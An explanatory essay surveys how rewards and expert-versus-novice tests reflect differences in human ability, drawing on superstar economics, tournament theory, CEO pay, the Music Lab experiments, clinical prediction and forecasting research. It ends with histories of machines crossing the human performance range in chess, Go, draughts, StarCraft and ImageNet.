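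Other evidence suggests that AI could widen the gap. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated the share of AI-modified text in 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The share was higher in papers whose first authors posted preprints more often. If prolific authors use AI more and it speeds up their work, their lead will grow. The correlation could also arise because AI makes its users prolific, or because people in fast-moving fields both publish and adopt new tools quickly.

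AI could raise paper counts in some fields and lower them in others. In a mathematical model from *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026), AI makes researchers' time more valuable, so they spend less time improving results that are already good enough to publish. Where AI helps them find the best projects quickly, they become choosier about which ones to develop. A scientist with better projects might then publish fewer papers than one who uses AI mainly to write faster.

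*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for broader changes in vocabulary, topic diversity and how papers connect, and found that the effect on science as a whole was still limited. Those measures don't show whether output has become more or less concentrated. A better test would compare the top 1 percent's share of papers before and after AI tools arrived, using records of who used the tools instead of inferring use from the papers.

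## Markets and tournaments: theory and experiments on large rewards for small differences

Ordinary wages understate the differences between workers, as Bishop found for new hires. But at the top of some professions, pay seems to differ far more than ability does. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by a group that studies trends in AI, cites the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics. Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1 percent of his time, and most people don't know who came second.

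The economist Sherwin Rosen explained such outcomes in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. In his model, a small lead in ability can bring a large lead in income. Economists call this the *superstar effect*.

### Rosen's two conditions

The superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market, which is true of films but not of plumbing repairs. It also requires that a larger quantity of worse work does not make up for better work.

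Suppose there are two comedians, Mia and Leo, and every viewer would pay $10.50 to see Mia and $10.00 to see Leo, a difference of 5 percent. If they perform only live, in 200-seat halls, and more people want tickets than there are seats, both sell out. Over 100 nights Mia earns $210,000 and Leo earns $200,000, so their incomes also differ by 5 percent.

Now suppose that each records a show, that streaming it costs nothing, and that a million people each want to watch one show. Leo can cut his price almost to zero, but Mia can still charge just under 50 cents more than he can. Everyone chooses Mia, who earns about $500,000, while Leo earns nothing. With 100 million viewers she would earn about $50 million, although neither is funnier than before.

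Real markets are less extreme, because viewers disagree about who is funnier and watch more than one show. But income is price times audience, and a better performer can charge more and draw a larger audience. If Mia drew three times Leo's audience at a 5 percent higher price, she would earn 3.15 times as much.

In music streaming, higher earnings come mainly from larger audiences. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, and that other extremely popular acts earned $5 million to $25 million. It used the same rate of $0.004 per play for everyone, so the gaps in its estimates come entirely from the number of plays.

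Without the second condition, the size of the market wouldn't matter. If people enjoyed 21 minutes of Leo as much as 20 minutes of Mia, nobody would pay her more than 5 percent above his rate per minute. In an article from the American Economic Association, the economist Felix Koenig says that where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person, the very good person earns at most twice what each of them earns.

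Pay varies more in jobs where one person's work can reach many people. In US wage data that Epoch AI compiled, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. This comparison alone doesn't establish a superstar effect, because actors might also differ more in ability than drivers do.

*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) provides a better test, because local television stations opened in different places at different times, and each opening suddenly enlarged the market for nearby entertainers. In Koenig's 2021 working paper of the same title, a new station nearly tripled the audiences of the top entertainers. Pay rose most for these stars, and lesser entertainers were worse off. The effect on local pay disappeared once videotape allowed filming to move to the national level. A new station doesn't make entertainers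 better at their work, so the wider pay gaps must have come mostly from the larger audiences.

The same mechanism can make a machine's steady progress look sudden. Suppose a program's comedy starts 10 percent worse than Mia's and improves by one percentage point a month. The program earns nothing for ten months and takes the whole market in the eleventh. A sudden takeover of a market is therefore poor evidence of a short crossing time.

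### Prizes for finishing first

Some rewards depend only on the order in which people finish. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied contracts in which an employer sets fixed prizes in advance and gives the larger one to the worker who produces more, no matter how small the margin.

In their simplest model, two workers each decide how much to invest in skill, and each worker's output is skill plus luck. Both face the same costs, so they choose the same level of skill, and luck alone determines who wins. The prizes must still differ, because otherwise neither worker would gain anything by investing. The gap that leads both to invest the efficient amount is

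*W*₁ − *W*₂ = *V* / *g*(0),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two prizes, *V* is the value of a unit of output, and *g*(0) measures how likely the workers' luck is to be almost equal. If luck follows a bell curve, the gap is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of luck, measured in dollars.

Suppose each worker's output is worth $200,000 on average and luck has a standard deviation of $30,000. The winner then gets about $253,000 and the loser $147,000. If the standard deviation of luck rises to $50,000, the prizes become $289,000 and $111,000, and the ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 2.6, although the two workers remain equally skilled. When luck matters more, extra skill is less likely to change the result, so the employer has to offer a bigger gap to make investing in skill worthwhile.

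Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not triple that day. The president's salary may be a prize that motivates everyone who hopes to win the job.

Real contestants differ in ability, and employers and sports leagues sort them by it. Lazear and Rosen note that when organizers already know who is better, pay differences between contests work more like payment for output. So the pay gap between first-division and third-division footballers is better evidence of a difference in ability than the gap between a champion's prize and the runner-up's.

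Prizes can be very unequal even when they depend on how far apart the competitors finish. In 1902 Francis Galton proposed dividing the money between first and second place in proportion to how far each finished ahead of third. He found that if speeds follow a bell curve, the winner should get about three times as much as the runner-up. For example, if 100 runners average 10 kilometres an hour with a standard deviation of 1, the top three will typically run at about 12.5, 12.15 and 11.95. The winner would then get 2.8 times as much money as the runner-up for running 3 percent faster.

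### What a better chief executive is worth

A chief executive's decisions can affect an entire company, so the same talent is worth more at a larger one. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier (2008) modeled a market in which companies compete for executives and the largest company hires the best one. They then used data on pay and company values to estimate how much the executives differ in talent.

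In their 2004 data, the 250th-largest US company was worth about $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. Suppose this company could replace its chief executive, who ranks 250th in talent, with the best one in the country at no extra salary. Its value would rise by

0.5 × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million / $25 billion = 0.016 percent,

or about $4 million. The numbers 0.5 and 2/3 depend on how company size and pay vary with rank. In the same model, the top executive earns 530 percent more than number 250, or about $53 million. The 250th company would not pay an extra $44 million for a gain of $4 million, but a much larger company might.

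The estimate of 530 percent assumes that a company's size is exactly inversely proportional to its rank. The largest company would then be worth $6.25 trillion, far more than any company in 2004. If the largest company were only 27 times as large as the 250th, the model would predict pay three times as high as at the 250th.

Gabaix and Landier also give an argument that does not depend on a particular curve. If a company worth $25 billion declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, its board must expect that person to add less than 0.1 percent to the company's value.

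Both arguments assume a competitive market, and both measure boards' beliefs about executives' talent. Boards see only noisy records, so Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that true differences in talent are surely larger. If luck accounted for half of the variance in executives' records, the standard deviation of a board's best estimates would be about 71 percent of that of true talent.

Evidence for a link between pay and company size is mixed. US chief executives' pay and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, later found that company values fell by 17 percent from 2007 to 2009 while pay fell by 28 percent, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. But the simple model doesn't fit the period from 1936 to 1970, when executives' pay hardly changed, or Japan in the 1980s.

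Some economists think executives use weak boards to overpay themselves. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if just a tenth of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives would double, with no change in anyone's talent.

### The Music Lab experiments

In Rosen's model, buyers know which performer is better. Adler (2005) notes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how success in the arts relates to talent. Rosen thought stars were more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their success suggests. Others have proposed that equally good artists could have very unequal success because people follow one another's choices.

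This is hard to test in a real market, because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories using a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. According to the *Supporting Online Material* (2006) by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, each world had about 700 participants and the independent group about 1,400.

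A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Each half was about the size of one world, so the small number of participants doesn't explain the difference.

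Better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A hit was therefore reasonable evidence that a song was not among the worst, but weak evidence that it was better than a song with moderate sales.

The first experiment displayed the songs in a random order, while the second listed them by number of downloads. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to stronger social influence. But some participants may have clicked on whatever was at the top. The participants also differed, with women making up 36 percent of the first experiment and 74 percent of the second. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random.

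In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* reversed the popularity rankings so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not hold for the market as a whole.

This resembles cumulative advantage in science, except that the recordings are the same in every world, so success can't improve a song the way a grant might improve a scientist's next paper. Salganik and colleagues conclude that Rosen's explanation of inequality is incomplete, because some inequality comes from people influencing each other. They expect these effects to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

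### What AI researchers earn

Epoch AI applies Rosen's model to AI researchers. It roughly estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for a few stars, a ratio of roughly 600. Most researchers at the leading companies earn around a million dollars. The figure for the stars comes from news reports, so it is less reliable than the survey figures for academics.

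Both of Rosen's conditions seem to hold. ChatGPT had nearly a billion users when Epoch AI published the essay, and a handful of models served them all, so one researcher's improvement could reach all of them. Quantity is also a poor substitute for quality when a company lacks the computing power to test every idea. A researcher who is twice as good could therefore earn far more than twice as much.

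In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $100 million and a very good researcher earns $1 million, the company could afford to pay the star $101 million, which is 101 times the pay for 1.5 times as many insights.

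If experiments are scarce and nobody else would have found the third insight, it could be worth $100 million to the company, even though the star is only modestly more able. If experiments were plentiful, the company could instead give two very good researchers ten experiments each and get four insights.

The example also depends on very good researchers all noticing the same things. If they noticed different things, a second one would on average find a fifth of the remaining eight insights, bringing the total to 3.6. The two together would then beat the star even with only ten experiments. Epoch AI describes a model like this by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which each additional researcher of the same quality contributes less than the one before. In such a model, stars also become less valuable as their number grows, so each of many excellent researchers might earn less than one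 who had no equals.

Other things can raise pay without any difference in skill. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Companies may also think they are in a race for an enormous prize, where even a small improvement in their chances is worth a lot. Epoch AI suggests this may explain the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to researchers at OpenAI. It compares them to the huge sums high-frequency traders pay to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

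A hundredfold pay gap is therefore not evidence of a hundredfold gap in quality, though it doesn't show that the gap is small either. If research requires several skills whose effects multiply, as in Shockley's account of publishing, the best researchers could be many times better than average, and pay would be just as unequal. Nobody has a measure of researcher quality good enough to tell how large the gap is.

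The distinction affects forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research. Epoch AI points out that simulating a top researcher might speed up progress much more than simulating an average one if top researchers' pay reflects their quality, but perhaps not if it mostly reflects the market.

### Reading rewards as evidence of ability

Rewards tend to overstate differences in ability when they depend more on who is ahead than on how far ahead, or when one person's work can serve a whole market. If a pay gap would widen when the audience grew tenfold and everyone's ability stayed the same, the gap partly reflects the size of the market.

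| Measure | Overstates differences in ability when | Understates them when |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes and titles | The contestants finish close together | The winner is far ahead, because the prize doesn't grow with the margin |
| Sales and downloads | One product can serve everyone, or buyers copy each other | Everyone sells out, so the better performer can't sell more |
| Top salaries | Small improvements affect a huge company or many users | Several people are equally good, so employers need not bid much for any one of them |
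| Ordinary wages | A promotion brings a large raise without a change in skill | Employers pay everyone in a job about the same |

Pay can also rise more slowly than responsibility. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to managers below the chief executive and find that a job with eight times the effect on a company's value pays only twice as much. So a company can pay two managers fairly similar salaries even when hiring someone better would matter far more in one job than in the other.

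## Tests of experts against novices and simple formulas

Researchers can give experts and beginners the same task and score both, instead of inferring ability from pay. In some fields the experts do far better. A chess master beats a beginner almost every time, and nobody plays a violin concerto without years of training. Surgeons also keep improving for a long time. In 2007 Andrew Vickers and colleagues studied 7,765 men with prostate cancer and their 72 surgeons. They estimated that the cancer returned within five years in 17.9 percent of patients whose surgeon had done 10 such operations before, compared with 10.7 percent of those whose surgeon had done 250.

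In other fields, such as predicting how a psychiatric patient will fare or who will win an election, long training brings little measurable advantage, and a simple formula often beats the experts. The gap between experts and novices in these fields could be small because nobody can do the task well, so it is weaker evidence for a narrow human range than it first appears.

### Clinicians and formulas

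In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. *Clinical* prediction relies on a person's judgment of the information, while *statistical* prediction applies a fixed rule to it, such as a weighted sum of test scores. Meehl found 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the rule did at least as well in nearly all of them.

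By 1996 there were 136 such studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl judged the formula clearly better than the clinicians in 64 of them, about equal in 64 and worse in 8. They attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to clinicians having information that the formula lacked. The formulas' advantage was small on average. A meta-analysis led by William Grove in 2000 found them about 10 percent more accurate.

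In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians, some of them trainees, the personality test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67 percent of the time. A rule that added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cutoff was right 70 percent of the time. In a follow-up, clinicians practiced on more patients and saw the correct diagnosis after each decision, but none matched the rule, even after 4,000 practice judgments.

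*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more training or practice were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. A follow-up on studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, found a difference of 0.16. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen experienced clinician has a 53 percent chance of being more accurate than a less experienced one.

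Short tests make such leads look smaller than they are, because luck affects the scores. If only a quarter of the variance in scores came from lasting differences in accuracy, the true lead would still be small, at 0.24 standard deviations, and the experienced clinician would be more accurate 57 percent of the time.

Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, who study decision-making, pointed out in 1991 that experts think differently from novices. They search for information more selectively and notice when one fact changes the meaning of another. Yet they predict little better than novices and usually worse than simple models. Some of what experts notice is useful only in rare cases. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. People who are allowed to overrule a formula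 tend to see such exceptions too often.

Experts also apply their own knowledge inconsistently. Suppose an expert's usual way of weighing the facts would give predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes if the expert followed it exactly. If the expert's actual judgments correlate at only 0.8 with those predictions, and the deviations are random, the judgments will correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the outcomes. A formula fitted to the expert's past judgments removes the deviations, so it can predict better than the expert. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that the advantage of such formulas is larger after correcting for measurement error.

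### Therapists' results over the years

Researchers can also measure how much clinicians' patients improve. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists and their 6,591 patients at the counseling center of a US university. The patients filled in a symptom questionnaire before each session, and by the end of treatment they had improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations. Patients mostly went to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists did not systematically get the hardest cases.

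With each year of experience therapists gained, their patients' average improvement fell by 0.012 standard deviations, which Goldberg and colleagues translate into one fewer success for every 148 patients. The decline remained when they controlled for the severity of patients' symptoms, the length of treatment and the size of therapists' caseloads. Experienced therapists had slightly fewer patients drop out after the first session or two, though.

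The therapists also differed little from one another. Differences between them accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in patients' improvement, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between therapists. The average improvement was 0.94, so the coefficient of variation was 12 percent, the same as for simple reaction time among New Zealand adults. This figure understates how much therapists' skill varies, because some patients would have recovered anyway. If half of the improvement would have happened without therapy, the coefficient for the therapists' own contribution would be 23 percent.

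Results improved over time for 39 percent of the therapists. But half of the therapists had treated 19 patients or fewer, so many of those upward trends must be due to chance. In the statistical model that allows for this, the yearly trend has a standard deviation of about 0.017 across therapists, which would mean that roughly a quarter were really getting better.

FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 study that also found largely no link between experience and results. Neither study shows that therapists can't learn. Half of the therapists in the American study had less than three years of data, and although they could see their patients' scores, they didn't have to use them. A second study from 2016, at an agency with a clearer feedback system, suggested that therapists can improve.

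Closer supervision may help, but the evidence is limited. Chow, a psychologist who trains therapists, describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan of 45 trainees whose supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. Clients' distress fell as the trainees gained supervised hours, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but a trainee's later clients did no better than the earlier ones. The trainees may have learned about particular clients without getting better at therapy in general. But the study had fewer than five clients per trainee, so it could easily have missed a general improvement.

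In *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015) reported that the time therapists spent improving their skills predicted their clients' results, while years of experience did not. That finding came from only 17 therapists, and FORRT records a failed attempt to replicate it.

### Political forecasts and stock picks

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing experts on politics and economics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that 284 experts gave him about 29,000 predictions. Collins describes the method and results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided the probability among three outcomes, such as economic growth below, within or above a stated range.

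The experts barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome one chance in three, and they lost to rules that extended recent trends. They were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were terrible. People who guess confidently without knowledge score worse than equal odds, so the human range on this task extends well below the score of someone who knows nothing and gives every outcome the same chance. The economist Bryan Caplan adds that equal odds were hard to beat because Tetlock asked difficult questions and left out absurd answers, such as the economy growing by a million percent, that forecasters could have earned points for ruling out.

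Later work found people who were consistently better at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the design. The winning team, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, named its most accurate 2 percent *superforecasters* after each year. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead.

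In the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that individuals' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, so luck alone did not produce the best scores. Some of the superforecasters' continued success may have come from working in teams with one another. The project also benefited from how it combined people's forecasts, and *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes the project's results against other experts to its best combining method rather than to superforecasters alone.

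According to Tetlock, hardly anyone beats simple extrapolation when forecasting five years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found an exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked whose borders would change. The study used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The two groups scored about the same on borders (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others).

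The nuclear result is fragile because only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became new declared nuclear powers.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman examined the yearly results of about 25 advisers at an investment firm over eight years. The average correlation between their rankings in any two years was 0.01, so an adviser's ranking in one year was practically useless for predicting their ranking in another. But share prices already reflect much of what other well-informed investors know, so someone who picks shares at random benefits from their research. The gap in results between experts and beginners would therefore be small even if the experts knew far more.

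### Regular cues and feedback

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau tried to explain why studies of experts disagreed so much. Studies of weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters had mostly found real skill, while studies of clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers mostly had not. Shanteau argued that the difference came from the tasks these experts performed.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
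|---|---|
| They judge things, such as soil or cattle | They judge what people will do |
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes while they judge it |
| Similar problems come up repeatedly | Each problem is unusual |
| They find out whether they were right | They seldom find out |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |
| They commonly use decision aids | They rarely have any |

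In 2009, Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, reduced such lists to two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and a bad move soon loses a piece. In an interview on the podcast Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology, the psychologist Terence Tracey discusses why therapy is a less structured profession. Patients may get better or worse for reasons unrelated to treatment, and therapists often never learn the outcome. Following Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth, Chow calls favorable learning environments "kind" and unfavorable ones "wicked".

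As in poker, luck does not rule out expertise, provided the cues are regular. Ruscio (2006) uses Scrabble, which also involves chance, as a model for clinicians. With enough study and practice, some players find the best or nearly the best move almost effortlessly. Unlike therapists choosing what to say, they can check later whether a better move was available.

Experience without feedback may even do harm. *Systematic review*, by Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai, collected studies of how physicians' years in practice relate to the quality of their care. Only 2 percent of the studies found that more experienced physicians did better on every outcome. Doctors who trained long ago may be following outdated advice, so this doesn't show that doctors learn nothing on the job. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Caddick, Fraundorf and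 colleagues note that experience makes physicians quick and accurate at recognizing patterns but can also harm their judgment.

### How much practice explains

Even where training works, people may differ for other reasons. Anders Ericsson, who had helped train SF's digit span, argued in 1993 with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer that expert performance largely reflects *deliberate practice*, structured activity designed to improve performance. They asked violinists to estimate their past practice. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. The researchers said they could explain why exceptional performers are rare without assuming that innate talent is rare.

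Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested this claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* by combining 157 correlations from 88 studies, with 11,135 people. In the corrected results, given in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 24 percent of the variance in performance in games, 23 percent in music, 20 percent in sports, 5 percent in education and 1 percent in professions. The figure for professions is based on only seven correlations from 321 people.

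The 24 percent figure for games corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Correcting for errors in people's estimates and in the performance measures raises the explained share to 34 percent in chess and 30 percent in music.

Practice also mattered more where the task was more predictable, as Kahneman and Klein's first condition would suggest. It explained 24 percent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

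Ericsson (2016) criticized a later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016), for counting almost any activity connected with a sport as deliberate practice, even watching games on television. He argued that deliberate practice consists of tasks that a teacher selects for one person, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. He had already rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 analysis because they did not meet his criteria. Hambrick and colleagues answered that he had earlier cited several of those studies, including some of his own, as evidence for deliberate practice. A narrower definition might strengthen the correlation with performance, but if only one of the 88 studies meets it, there is little evidence that practice explains most of the difference between people.

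Barnett guesses that people with equal background and motivation learn at roughly equal rates. In a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players who reached master level reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice, almost an eightfold range. People remember their practice hours badly, and players differ in when they start and who teaches them, so the true range in learning speed is probably narrower, but it would have to be much narrower to support Barnett's guess.

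Practice can have a large effect on skill even when it explains little of the variance between people. If every violinist had practiced for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variance in their skill, though none of them could have played without it. Most of the difference between a beginner and an expert comes from training, even if people with the same training reach very different levels of skill.

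### Similar people or a low ceiling

A small gap between experts and novices may mean that people have similar abilities. It may also mean that there is a low limit on how well anyone can do the task, because most of the outcome can't be predicted from the available information. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock calls this limit the "optimal forecasting frontier."

Such a ceiling can be low. Suppose that one of three outcomes has a 50 percent chance and the others 25 percent each, and that no information available beforehand could improve on these probabilities. If a forecast's score is the sum of its squared errors for the three outcomes, a forecaster who gives them equal odds scores 0.667. One who knows the exact probabilities scores 0.625 on average, only 6 percent better. Everyone who avoids overconfidence will look about equally good, and even a machine of unlimited intelligence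 could beat the best human only slightly.

The clearest evidence against a low ceiling is a person or method that does better. In Lewis Goldberg's experiment, the clinicians were right 62 percent of the time and the simple rule 70 percent, so the test scores contained more information than the clinicians had used. Guessing would have been right half of the time. If 70 percent was the ceiling, the clinicians had achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. If a better method could reach 95 percent, they had achieved only 27 percent. A formula can prove that the ceiling is higher than people thought, but it can't show where the ceiling is, because nobody knows the best possible method.

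Combining forecasts provides a similar test. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who explain everything with one big idea. According to Collins, the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. Much of their poor performance therefore came from errors that averaging could remove, not from the unpredictability of politics.

In the long-range forecasts, the answer differed between two topics. The baseline for comparison is a forecaster who knows only how often the events happen and gives every country the same probability. Relative to that baseline, the nuclear specialists' ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones removed 59 percent of the uncertainty, and the other forecasters' removed 30 percent, so the others could clearly have done better. On borders, specialists removed 26 percent and the others 30 percent. The remaining 70 percent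 or so may have been chance, or may have depended on things neither group knew.

Researchers can also look for cases that match on everything the forecaster sees but turn out differently. If 70 percent of patients with identical records recover, no method that uses only those records can be right about more than 70 percent of them. With enough cases, this gives an estimate of the maximum accuracy that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. A blood test or a longer interview could raise that maximum by distinguishing patients who had looked the same.

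How far machines can surpass people may depend on which of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions is missing. Where there are no regular cues, a machine may cross the human range almost at once and then improve very little. Meehl's formulas matched clinicians in the 1950s without a computer, and methods for predicting violence by psychiatric patients improved only modestly between 1970 and 2000. Where the cues are regular but people seldom get feedback, machines may be able to far surpass the best human. Radiologists rarely learn which of their past scans turned out to show cancer, but a program can train on thousands of old scans paired with the patients' later diagnoses.

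## Histories of machines passing from beginner to champion level

The record of past machines can show how fast machines improve, which measurements of people can't. AI Impacts has compiled short histories of machine performance at several tasks, most of them from October 2020. For each task, it looked for the year when machines matched weak human performers and the year when they matched or passed the best.

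| Task | Low human level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | 1996, already close to experts | 2016 | 10 years as stated, 20 by the dates |

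Machines took decades to cross the range in all four games but only three years for photographs. Part of that difference comes from where the researchers set the start and end of the range.

### Choosing the start and the end

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of AI's crossing of the human range to about 1957, when the first complete chess program appeared. The program's rating of about 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950.

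AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the chess engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, higher than any human rating before or since. Many people would choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and that date would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts didn't use it because one short match doesn't show which player was stronger overall.

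If these ratings are roughly right, machines gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since Rybka. So engines kept improving at about the same rate while passing the best humans, like the AI arrow in Yudkowsky's story, though they took half a century to cross the human range instead of a month.

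The starting dates are even less certain in the other games. Early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. These guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end date is more certain. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If win-loss ratios multiply, as the Elo formula assumes, the newer version should win more than half its games against Ke Jie as long as the May version could win more than 11 percent.

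Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television in 1956. According to a later book by Jonathan Schaeffer, the program could easily beat novices, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats the evidence for that date as weak. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, and Chinook took the title without winning a game in the match.

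Korzekwa (2020) starts AI's crossing of the human range in StarCraft in 1998, when the game came out, because programmers said in private that a bot could have beaten a new player from the beginning. The crossing ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end points come from different games, and the world champion was probably still considerably better than AlphaStar.

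In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its low human level on five volunteers, who were right between 74 and 89 percent of the time, with a median of 81. The top level came from one annotator who had learned many of the categories by practicing on a few hundred images and was right 94.9 percent of the time. Programs took at least 14 years to reach the volunteers' level. They passed the median volunteer in 2012 and the annotator in 2015. Hardly anyone practices this task, so the human range may have been narrow mainly because nobody had spent years trying to get better at it.

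*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, counts the same 5.1 percent error rate as average human performance. It calls a program superhuman only when the program makes half as many errors, which moves the end of the crossing to 2017. For limit Texas Hold'em poker, the project puts the crossing at 18 years, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an essentially unbeatable one in 2015. But a program developed in 2007 had already beaten a team of six professionals, and ending the crossing there would shorten it to about a decade.

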